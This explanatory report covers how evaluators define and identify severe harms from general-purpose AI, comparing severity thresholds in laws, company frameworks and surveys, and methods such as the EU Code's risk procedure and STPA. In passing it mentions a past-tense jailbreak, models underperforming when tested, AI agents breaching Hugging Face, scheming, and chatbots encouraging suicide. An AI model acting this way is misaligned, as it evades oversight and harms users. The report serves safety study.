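# How evaluators identify severe harms from general-purpose AI, and how the predictions compare with real incidents

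## Hazards, harms and incidents: the terms and the two kinds of evidence

Evaluators try to find out how general-purpose AI models could contribute to deaths, attacks or other serious damage, and they check their answers against what happens once people use the models. They work at AI companies, non-profit testing groups, government institutes and regulators. The harms they study may fall on one person, such as a user who dies by suicide after conversations with a chatbot, or on the public, as in a biological attack or a cyberattack on a power grid. Much of evaluators' vocabulary comes from product safety and risk management, where some everyday words have narrower meanings.

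### Why general-purpose AI is hard to assess

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, and companies can build it into many products. The best-known examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train such a model on very large collections of text, images or other data, rather than programming it for each task. The finished model can summarise a contract, write software or discuss a user's divorce.

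Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report distinguishes a model from the AI system built around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. Another company can pay to use a model like GPT-5 in its own customer-service chatbot.

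An evaluator of car brakes knows what the brakes are for and can test them against a required stopping distance. But nobody, including the company that made it, has a complete list of uses for a general-purpose model. A model sold for office work may also answer questions about medicine doses. Users also phrase requests in ways that no tester tried. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get round a model's safety training.

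A few models now underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one model can appear in all the products built on it at once. Those products differ in their filters, instructions and users, so evaluators cannot determine how safe a product is by testing only the bare model, and they learn little about it from testing another product. Systems in older safety-critical industries often have to meet a numerical threshold for reliability, but computer scientists cannot yet give that kind of assurance about a general-purpose model.

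### Six terms and one example

A chatbot built on a general-purpose model might sometimes give dangerous advice to a person in crisis. In most conversations it suggests a helpline, but in a few, perhaps after many hours, it agrees with the person that nobody can help.

A **hazard** is a source of possible harm. The chatbot's tendency to give such advice is a hazard from the day of release, even if nobody in crisis ever opens the app. Perset and Aranda (2024) wrote *Defining AI incidents and related terms* for the OECD, an intergovernmental body that develops common policy standards. The paper defines an AI hazard as an event or circumstance in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". Perset and Aranda add that hazards can lie in a system's design, training and operating context as well as in the model. For the chatbot, that could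 include a missing helpline link or an advertisement that presents it as a substitute for a therapist.

**Harm** is actual damage to people, property, rights, institutions or the environment. If the person follows the advice and is injured, the injury is a harm. Worsening of the person's depression is also a harm, because Perset and Aranda count psychological harm as harm to health. They also use "harm" broadly to include damage that has not happened yet, which blurs the line with hazard. It is simpler to keep the word for damage that has occurred.

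**Risk** combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. The OECD's explainer *Name it to tame it* gives the example of a chemical plant: the risk from an explosion is greater where many people live nearby. The chatbot's risk likewise depends on how many people in crisis use it. As an invented example, suppose a million such people use it in a year, it gives dangerous advice to one in 10,000 of them, and one in 20 of those people comes to harm by following it. A hundred people would receive the advice and five would come to harm. With 10,000 such users instead of a million, the hazard would be the same, but the risk would be a hundred times smaller, at about one person harmed every 20 years.

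An **incident** is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm. The OECD definition covers four kinds:

- injury or harm to health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The word "indirectly" means that the event counts as an incident even though a person has to read the chatbot's advice and act on it before anyone is injured. Misuse also counts, as do uses that the developer never intended.

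A **serious incident** is one whose harm reaches a level set by law. Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, one person's death or serious harm to one person's health is enough. The Act also lists serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Perset and Aranda based their definition on a draft of the Act, with small differences, such as requiring a breach of rights to be serious, which the Act's text does not. They also let each jurisdiction decide what "serious" means. Some frameworks instead grade severity on a numerical scale.

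*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines a **near miss** as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. For example, a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice, and a friend happens to telephone just as the person is about to act on it. The safety and security chapter, "the Code" for short, is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. It applies to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The OECD classes near misses as hazards and sets a lower bar, since the event need only have been capable of leading to some kind of incident. Two organisations could therefore read the same chat logs and report different numbers of near misses. Many near misses would never reach either organisation, because there is no injured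 person to file a complaint.

### Who the evaluators are and what they can see

Developers' own staff usually know the most about a model, including what data went into it, what safety problems came up during training and how it did in internal tests. Bengio and colleagues note that much of this information never reaches outsiders. Leading companies also run internal systems that are more capable than anything they sell. Developers who sign the Code commit to giving their test teams the model's written-out reasoning where appropriate, along with the version that has the fewest safeguards, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is an appropriate amount of time for most tests. The weakness of relying on developers' staff is that their company may lose customers to a less careful rival if it delays a release for more testing.

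Outside testers have less of that conflict and, until recently, had much less access. The best known is METR, a non-profit organisation that tests what models can do on their own and reviews developers' risk reports. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes the older arrangement, in which outsiders often tested the final version of a model shortly before its public release. But OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 these covered areas such as offensive cybersecurity and planning laboratory work. Under the Code, signatories also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or an early search finds nobody qualified.

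Independent evaluators gained more access to AI companies' models during 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the team's six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic cannot block what they publish, though it can ask them to remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data. Other testers have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

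OpenAI followed in November by making agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organisation gets the material its assessment needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but judged that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged in September. He also reports that Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

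Government institutes also test models. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, OpenAI named the UK institute (now the UK AI Security Institute) and its US counterpart among the bodies that had tested its models. Outside assessors of OpenAI's o3 model received early versions as well as launch candidates. The survey covered testing that companies had commissioned, so this kind of access depended on the developer's consent.

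The EU AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, works largely from documents, most of them written by the developers. Developers who follow the Code send the Office their full, unredacted safety framework and a report on each model before release. The report contains all test results relevant to the model's systemic risks and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The Office can ask for more samples, and it also receives reports of serious incidents.

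### What tests can establish and what incidents can establish

Evaluators draw on two kinds of evidence. Test evidence covers what a model does under conditions the evaluator has arranged. For the chatbot, an evaluator might write several hundred conversations in the voice of a person in crisis, run them and count the dangerous replies. Incident evidence covers what has happened to real people and comes from sources such as court filings, news reports, complaints and the developer's own logs.

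The great advantage of tests is that they can provide evidence before anyone is hurt. For a harm that has never occurred, such as an epidemic started with a model's help, they supply most of the direct evidence about the model. Their weakness is external validity, meaning how well a test result predicts what happens outside the test. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The retrained models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or confirming a user's false beliefs, yet their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable models. A company that made its chatbot friendlier could therefore make it more dangerous to a person in crisis without any change in its test scores.

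Models can also behave differently when the situation looks like a test, and in experiments some have performed below their real ability. A test that finds no hazard is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it appears, especially when the testers had little time or access.

Evidence from incidents requires no such extrapolation, because the harm has already happened. But information about an incident is often scattered, and Samwald and colleagues warn that some of it may be gone by the time the developer hears of the event. Incident records also lag behind the technology, since a harm that came to light this year may involve a model that the developer has already replaced. And a lack of recorded incidents is weak evidence that a rare catastrophe won't happen, or that an ability models gained last month is safe. People disagree about how far governments should act before incidents provide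 proof of harm.

An incident made public in the summer of 2026 exposed a gap in testing. AI agents at OpenAI, models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) reports that a wave of similar admissions followed. Apollo Research argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells its services as an evaluator and gains from wider access, but a test just before release does come too late to prevent harm that a model has already done inside the company. METR had argued in January 2025 that testing before release was not an adequate way to manage AI risk.

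In the invented chatbot example, neither tests nor incident reports are enough on their own to estimate the risk. Tests can estimate how often the chatbot gives dangerous advice (the one in 10,000 figure) if the test conversations resemble real ones. The number of people in crisis who use the chatbot has to come from usage data, and tests provide very little evidence about how many of those people will act on what they read. Incident reports provide some evidence about that, but five reported injuries could be all there were or only a tenth of them, and some of those people might have come to harm without the chatbot.

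An evaluator who uses both kinds of evidence has roughly the following steps to work through, and a new incident can send the work back to an earlier one:

1. Decide how bad a harm must be to count as severe.
2. List the harms that the model could cause, and how each could come about.
3. Test whether the model could contribute to them, both for the public and for individual users.
4. Estimate how likely each harm is and how large it would be.
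5. Find and report the serious incidents that occur.
6. Judge whether the AI caused the harm.
7. Measure how often incidents happen for a given amount of use.
8. Compare the incidents with the hazards on the list, and correct the list and the tests.

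## How bad a harm must be to count as severe

Legislators, companies and researchers disagree on how bad a harm must be to count as severe. Under the EU AI Act, one death counts as a serious incident, while a 2026 survey of AI experts reserved its top level for harms such as more than a million deaths. Evaluators need a threshold before they start, because it determines which harms are worth listing and how strong the evidence of safety has to be.

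### The lines now in use

California enacted SB 53, its law on the most capable AI models, in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the text. The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things in that incident:

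- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or, had a person done it, to murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Large developers must publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks, so this threshold mainly determines which dangers the plan has to cover. The law sets a much lower threshold for reports to the state. A "critical safety incident" includes any loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, even to one person, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer and nobody is hurt.

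The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same numbers and three kinds of conduct. It adds that a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as damage to property. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

OpenAI uses two thresholds for "severe harm". The *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out when a model's abilities call for stronger safeguards, defines it as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to explain how it complies with the Californian law and the EU's Code, uses a lower threshold that includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident.

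The higher threshold may change. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, whose current version dates from April 2025. OpenAI was still using the framework to classify a new model in *Path to Astra* on September 1.

The UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), a government body that advises on security threats, grades harms on several levels in its risk assessments. Its "severe" level covers a single incident that causes 101 to 1,000 deaths, thousands of casualties, or an economic impact in the billions of pounds, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026).

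*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed experts using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasons. The survey used a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) to compare very different risks. Each level has an anchor, which describes how much harm belongs there.

| Line | People | Money | Counted over | Made for |
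|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: serious incident | One death, or serious harm to one person's health | Serious harm to property, no sum given | Each incident | Triggering a report |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act: loss of control as a critical safety incident | One death or bodily injury | None | Each incident | Triggering a report |
| Saeri and colleagues: substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Five years | Ranking risks |
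| SB 53 and RAISE Act: catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | A single incident | Deciding which risks need a plan and safeguards |
| NPSA: severe | 101 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties | Billions of pounds | A single incident | Grading security risks |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*: severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not stated | Triggering safeguards |
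| Saeri and colleagues: severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Five years | Ranking risks |
| Saeri and colleagues: catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion | Five years | Ranking risks |

"Catastrophic" starts at 51 people under California's SB 53 and at more than a million in the survey, about 20,000 times as many. An accident that killed 60 people could be catastrophic under SB 53 but only "substantial" on the survey's scale. If experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 10%, readers can't interpret that figure without knowing which definition the experts used.

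The thresholds differ largely because they serve different purposes. A report takes a developer some hours of work, so legislators can ask for one after a single death. Holding back a model is a much greater burden, and a company that did so over every possible injury would never release anything. A scale for ranking risks needs a top level that few risks reach, so that it can distinguish the worst risks from less severe ones.

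The documents' different purposes don't fully explain why OpenAI has two thresholds for severe harm, since both documents deal with safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes the *Preparedness Framework*'s description of its highest level of cyberattack ability. That description matches the top tier in the newer document word for word, although "severe harm" starts at about 50 deaths in one document and at thousands in the other. The death toll in the definition probably had little influence on where OpenAI set its threshold for abilities.

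Developers cannot count deaths before a model is released, so they look for abilities that could lead to severe harm. OpenAI placed its Astra model at the highest cyber level in September 2026 because, with the right tools and access, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Google DeepMind's September 2025 threshold for cyberattacks refers instead to the outcome, and a model crosses it by giving attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Outsiders cannot check whether a model has crossed that threshold unless they know what "severe" means.

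### A safety case without a definition

Google DeepMind argued in a safety case published in 2025 that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was not able to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Barrett and colleagues reviewed the safety case from outside the company. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They had trouble with its main claim because the safety case gave examples of severe harm, such as cyberattacks and a model copying itself, but no definition and no numbers. They found a definition in another of the company's papers, which describes severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". That paper excludes a self-driving car crash, on the grounds that fatal crashes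 already happen regularly, and includes the permanent destruction of humanity. It leaves society to decide which harms between those two count as severe.

That answer has some merit, since a company has no special authority to decide how many deaths are tolerable. But society has not decided, and the reviewers had to know what would disprove a claim that a model cannot cause severe harm before they could check it. They argued that the company had to state what scale of harm its argument covered. To proceed with the review, they drew on the RAISE Act and the NPSA's levels to define severe harm as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

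The reviewers' choice of threshold for severe harm affected their findings. The safety case was based on the premise that people working under a company's normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, and its conclusion was that a model would need the stealth of a highly skilled human to do so. The reviewers offered two counterexamples, neither of which involved stealth or a general-purpose model. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software release sent millions of unintended orders to the market in 45 minutes.

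The CrowdStrike failure exceeds the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion. Knight Capital's loss is less than half that amount, so by their own definition it is not an example of severe harm. Under OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars, neither case would count as severe, and neither would contradict DeepMind's assumption. Judging whether the safety case is sound therefore requires settling the definition of severe harm first.

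Many AI companies, like DeepMind, leave this open. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All 12 scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm that the company will accept. Many policies used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable criteria. The scores cover only published policies. Some companies may use firmer numbers internally, but an outside reviewer cannot hold them to those.

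### One event or many

The harm thresholds in SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to a single incident, which matters a great deal for general-purpose models, as two hypothetical cases show.

If a model gave a group expert-level help with a chemical weapon and 60 people died in the attack, the law would call the event catastrophic. The deaths would exceed the threshold of 50 in a single incident, and the model's help is on the law's list of conduct.

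In the other case, 600 users of a chatbot die by suicide over a year, each after long conversations in which it encouraged them to. Ten times as many people die than in the first case, but each death is a separate incident with one victim, so none comes close to the threshold, however high the total. Encouraging a suicide probably also falls outside the three kinds of conduct, so these deaths might not count even if the law allowed evaluators to add them up.

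Other thresholds rank the two cases differently. Under the AI Act, the attack would count as one serious incident and the suicides as up to 600, provided that the chatbot directly or indirectly led to each death. On the scale of Saeri and colleagues, which experts applied to outcomes over five years, the attack's 60 deaths would be "substantial" and the 600 suicides "severe". Neither case reaches the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* within a year. But that definition doesn't require the deaths to come from a single incident, so chatbot deaths at the same rate would pass 2,000 in the fourth year if the company chose to add them up.

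MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier draft of California's law that covered more than 100 deaths or serious injuries from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The final version, which already appears in a September 2025 committee analysis by the California State Assembly, lowers the number to 50 people but requires a single incident. This removed the words that might have covered a long series of small harms. Neither state's law defines "incident", so a lawyer could still argue that one faulty update behind all 600 deaths was a single incident. The earlier draft makes that argument harder in California, because it shows that the legislature dropped broader wording.

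Fraud and cybercrime raise the same problem. Anterola and colleagues cite FBI figures for 2024 of $16.6 billion in reported losses from 859,532 complaints, or about $19,300 per complaint. If AI tools raised those losses by a tenth through more frauds of the usual size, the extra losses would be about $1.7 billion a year. That total is well above the threshold in SB 53, but no single incident would come close to it. Anterola and colleagues point out that the law's threshold applies to one incident, while cybercrime estimates cover a year. Their own method uses expected harm per year.

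A severity threshold for single incidents has a serious advantage over one for yearly totals because it is easier to apply. An attack has a date, a place and a list of victims. For a yearly total, someone must decide which deaths to include and how many would have happened without the AI. The total also grows with the number of users. Evaluators should therefore count diffuse harms carefully and account for the number of users, but 600 deaths spread over a year are no less severe than 60 in one attack. An evaluator whose instructions mention only single incidents can still set a second threshold for yearly totals and report against both.

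### Harms with no natural unit

Deaths and financial losses can at least be counted, but there is no agreed way to convert one into the other. SB 53 pairs $1 billion in damage with 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $20 million per person. The survey's top level pairs $100 billion with a million deaths, or $100,000 per death. OpenAI's higher threshold implies about $100 million per person, if "thousands" starts at 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at 200 billion. Nobody proposed these figures as the price of a life, but an evaluator who treats the two halves of a threshold as equally bad is implicitly using its figure as one.

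Severity thresholds are harder to set for mental injury and loss of rights, because there is nothing obvious to count. One solution is to use a threshold without numbers, as the AI Act does for breaches of fundamental rights. This includes such harms but doesn't help evaluators decide whether a biased hiring tool used on 10,000 applicants is worse than one wrongful arrest.

Saeri and colleagues instead used a scale that covers ten areas of harm and describes the levels of intangible harm in words. Its top level includes both a million deaths and "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". These descriptions let experts rate harm to democratic norms or privacy, which they could not do on a scale of deaths and dollars.

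Nobody knows whether the harms described at the same level are equally bad. Saeri and colleagues raise this problem themselves, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also suspect that some experts concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. None of the descriptions fitted the survey's question about harm to AI systems themselves, so the organisers told experts to adapt the column for human and civil rights. Several replied that their ratings reflected confusion over the question more than any view of the risk.

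American state law leaves out most of these harms. Under SB 53, rights violations, however many, do not count as a catastrophic risk unless people also die, suffer serious injury or lose property. The law does not define "serious injury", so a court might include psychiatric illness. For loss of control, however, the law uses the term "bodily injury", which is much harder to read as including psychiatric illness.

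A harm that is hard to measure can also go unassessed even when it is officially in scope. OpenAI lists harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, among the systemic risks in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company estimates severity and probability for the other three categories, which are cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its work on manipulation is at an early stage. It has set no tiers for this category and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on testing before release.

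For mental injury, an evaluator can define severity levels by what happened to the person, such as distress that passed within days, an illness that needed treatment, a hospital stay, or a lasting inability to work. The evaluator should set these levels before anyone looks at the cases, because people may be tempted to move a boundary once a particular product is about to cross it. The evaluator should also publish a separate grade for each type of harm, because a single combined score hides how much weight each type was given, and readers may well disagree with those weights.

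### The case for a high line and for a low one

OpenAI says it sets a high threshold so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. This is reasonable, because a team that has to investigate every complaint about bad medical advice may have no time left to work on the risk of a biological weapon, which could kill more people than all the bad advice combined. A high threshold also produces few cases, so experts can examine each one closely. Smaller harms are harder to attribute to AI, because some of the people who use a very popular chatbot will die by suicide whatever it tells them.

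Supporters of numerical thresholds also argue that outsiders can audit them. Anterola and colleagues want all companies to share minimum thresholds, because a developer comes under pressure to match a rival's weaker or vaguer one. This is a good argument for clear thresholds, but it does not show that they should be high, since a threshold of one death is as clear as a threshold of a thousand.

The best argument for a low threshold is that people learn from small harms. Aviation and nuclear power became safer partly because investigators studied accidents and near misses. A company that looks only at events with thousands of victims will have nothing to study until one happens. A chatbot that has contributed to three deaths may have a fault that will contribute to 300 once more people use it. Barrett and colleagues also objected that DeepMind had not explained why its safety case left out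 lesser harms. Safety cases for medical devices specify outcomes for patients, and those for cars use scales of injury, so both routinely cover harm to one person.

A low threshold has drawbacks, including many reports of harms that the AI did not cause. These are acceptable when crossing the threshold leads to a report and an investigation, but much less so when it stops a release. Using a low threshold for reporting and a high one for the most drastic safeguards is reasonable, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act partly do this. But their low threshold covers only a few situations, such as loss of control or theft of a model that leads to injury. If a user in crisis dies after following the advice of a chatbot that is behaving as usual, the death will normally meet neither threshold.

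## Listing the harms a model could cause

If nobody thinks to list a harm, evaluators don't test for it or estimate its probability, and the gap may go unnoticed until people are hurt.

The Code contains a step-by-step procedure for listing the harms a model could cause. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, not the chapters on transparency and copyright.

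### The Code's procedure

Samwald and colleagues set out the procedure in two short passages. Measure 2.1 covers the list of risks, and Measure 2.2 covers the scenarios that explain how each risk could lead to harm. A developer who follows them does five things:

1. Compile a long list of risks that the model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
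2. Use evidence about AI in general, about this model and similar ones, and about past incidents to fill in that list.
3. Analyse the nature and sources of each risk, and keep the risks that are systemic.
4. Add four specified risks, whatever the analysis found.
5. Write scenarios for every risk that is now on the list.

The five types of risk are too broad to be much help alone, so the Code adds examples that developers must draw on. These include major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to democratic processes, child sexual abuse material and harm to public mental health. The types overlap. For example, the harm from a chatbot revealing someone's psychiatric history could belong under fundamental rights or public health. This overlap doesn't matter at this stage because the aim is to miss as few harms as possible.

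Developers can gather evidence that isn't specific to their model by searching the research literature and incident databases, looking at what competitors' models can do, and forecasting how AI will develop. They also use what they know about their own model and similar ones, including serious incidents, near misses and data on how people use them. At a meeting with signatories on July 17, 2026, the AI Office presented ways of using such data in risk assessments, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). An unreleased model has no users, so most of this evidence has to come from its predecessors.

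The third step is where risks can drop out. The Code gives three "essential characteristics" of a systemic risk, all taken from the AI Act:

- The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market.
- That impact can spread at scale across the value chain, for example through other companies' products built on the model.

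Six "contributing characteristics" also inform the decision, including whether the risk grows with the model's reach, whether it can take effect too fast for safeguards to keep up, and whether the damage is hard to reverse. The Code has no formula for weighing them.

Developers also look at where each risk comes from, because this affects which test they should use. The Code separates a model's capabilities (what it can do) from its propensities (what it tends to do) and its circumstances, such as the tools it can use and how many people use it. Testing a model's ability to find flaws in software requires a difficult task, while a tendency to agree with whatever users say may only show up over many ordinary conversations.

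The four risks that developers must always include are:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks:** the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

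Under Measure 2.2, which is a single sentence, developers must write "appropriate" scenarios, but they decide how many and how detailed. A useful scenario describes who is involved, what the model contributes and how the harm follows. In a scenario about cyber offence, a criminal group with little technical skill might ask a model to search a hospital supplier's software for flaws. The model finds one and writes a program to exploit it. The group then locks the records of 40 hospitals, and patients die because their treatment is delayed. An evaluator can examine each step separately, by testing whether the model can find such a flaw and by asking hospitals how long they can work without their records.

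### Finding what the list has missed

Evaluators can check a list of harms for gaps most quickly by comparing it with a published catalogue. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database, contains 1,725 risks that researchers collected from earlier frameworks and sorted into 24 subdomains. An evaluator can go through the subdomains in an afternoon and ask whether the model could cause each kind of harm. One subdomain covers overreliance and unsafe use. A team focused on cyberattacks might otherwise forget that some users will treat a chatbot as their only friend. But the database can only contain risks that somebody has already described, and the number of entries for a risk reflects how many people have written about it rather than how likely it is to happen.

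MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers that produces AI benchmarks, has a shorter list. Its AILuminate benchmark uses 12 hazard categories:

- violent crimes, non-violent crimes and sex-related crimes;
- child sexual exploitation;
- suicide and self-harm;
- indiscriminate weapons, such as chemical and biological ones;
- hate, defamation and violations of privacy;
- violations of intellectual property;
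- sexual content;
- specialised advice, such as unqualified medical or financial advice.

These categories are narrow enough for a rater to judge whether a single chatbot reply falls into them. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), an open letter from the Center for Democracy and Technology's European office and other groups, cited the MLCommons list as proof that identifying such hazards is practical. But categories this narrow can miss some harms. A user's growing dependence on a chatbot may not be visible in any single reply, and a list of bad replies is little help with an AI agent that deletes a company's files.

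Catalogues can't reveal a behaviour that is new to a particular model, so developers use open-ended red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave without a fixed list of things to look for. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) called for "significant amounts" of this exploratory work, including with outside testers such as those from civil society and universities. The final Code keeps open-ended testing but places it in the risk analysis, after developers have listed the risks. The testers' findings make that list more complete only if someone goes back and adds them.

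People who might be harmed, and those who work with them, can also point out risks. A crisis line volunteer knows how callers hint at suicide without using the word, but an engineer writing test conversations may not. The Code's signatories recognise the importance of involving "expert or lay representatives" of civil society and others, but this recognition appears in the introductory principles. Consultation works better for harms people have already encountered than for harms that would require an ability no released model has.

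Engineers take another approach and derive the hazards from the system's design. In failure mode and effects analysis, they ask what would happen if each component failed. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work backwards to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Both methods are most useful when accidents happen because something breaks, but a chatbot may harm a user even when every part works as its designers intended.

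### A small example of system-theoretic process analysis

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for accidents of that kind. The *STPA Handbook* (2018), which she wrote with John Thomas, explains the method. The analyst treats safety as a problem of control: people and machines give instructions, receive information about the results, and sometimes give the wrong instruction because that information is incomplete.

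Suppose a company runs a chatbot with a crisis monitor, a separate program that reads conversations and can interrupt them to show a helpline number. An STPA of this product has four steps.

The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. Here the loss is a user's death or injury, and the hazardous condition is that a user in acute crisis is talking to the chatbot and nothing directs them to human help.

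The next step is to draw a diagram of who controls what. The company's safety team sets the monitor's sensitivity, and the monitor can interrupt the chatbot. In the other direction, the monitor receives the user's messages, and the safety team receives users' ratings of their conversations and a weekly count of interruptions.

The analyst then takes each control action in the diagram and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the monitor's interruption, the results might look like this:

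| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The user describes a plan indirectly, and the conversation continues |
| It causes harm when given | The monitor cuts off a user who is calmly describing a past crisis, and the user learns to avoid the subject |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The helpline appears after three hours, when the chatbot has already agreed that nobody can help |
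| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The helpline appears once, and the chatbot's next reply picks up where it left off |

The last step is to work out why each of these could happen. The monitor might score every message separately, so a user's despair could build up over 200 mild messages without any of them reaching the threshold. Or the safety team might have made the monitor less sensitive because users gave interrupted conversations poor ratings. Neither case involves a malfunction, since the monitor applied its threshold correctly and the team acted on the information it had. The remedies are to score whole conversations and to show the team a sample of conversations that the monitor did not interrupt.

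A test of single replies would probably have missed both causes. But STPA depends heavily on the diagram. If the analyst leaves out other companies that build products on the same model, the analysis will miss the hazards in those products. The number of control actions also grows quickly in a real system. Because STPA gives no probabilities, the analyst may finish with a hundred unsafe actions and no indication of which matter most.

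### Public mental health, from the long list to the filter

Public mental health is a good test case for the Code's procedure because it passes most of the steps easily but could still be excluded. Suppose the risk is that a chatbot deepens vulnerable users' despair or delusions, and some of them then harm themselves.

The risk belongs on the long list because public mental health is one of the Code's examples. The developer can look for evidence in clinical reports, court cases, complaints and its own conversation logs. The experiment in which models trained to sound warm gave more unsafe medical advice is also relevant, because it suggests one way the hazard could arise.

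The sources of this harm are mostly the model's propensities and the circumstances of its use. The model tends to agree with users, a great many people use it, and some use it in place of a therapist. The Code's list of sources covers these fairly well, with entries for misalignment with human values, the number of end-users and inappropriate use. An ability to persuade may also contribute.

Two of the three essential characteristics are fairly easy to meet. One is a significant impact, which can come from foreseeable effects on public health. A very popular chatbot could have such effects even if it harmed only a tiny share of its users. The other is that the harm can spread across the value chain, which could happen because other companies may build companion apps on the same model. Several contributing characteristics also fit, because the risk grows with the number of users, an update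 can reach all of them within days, and death is irreversible.

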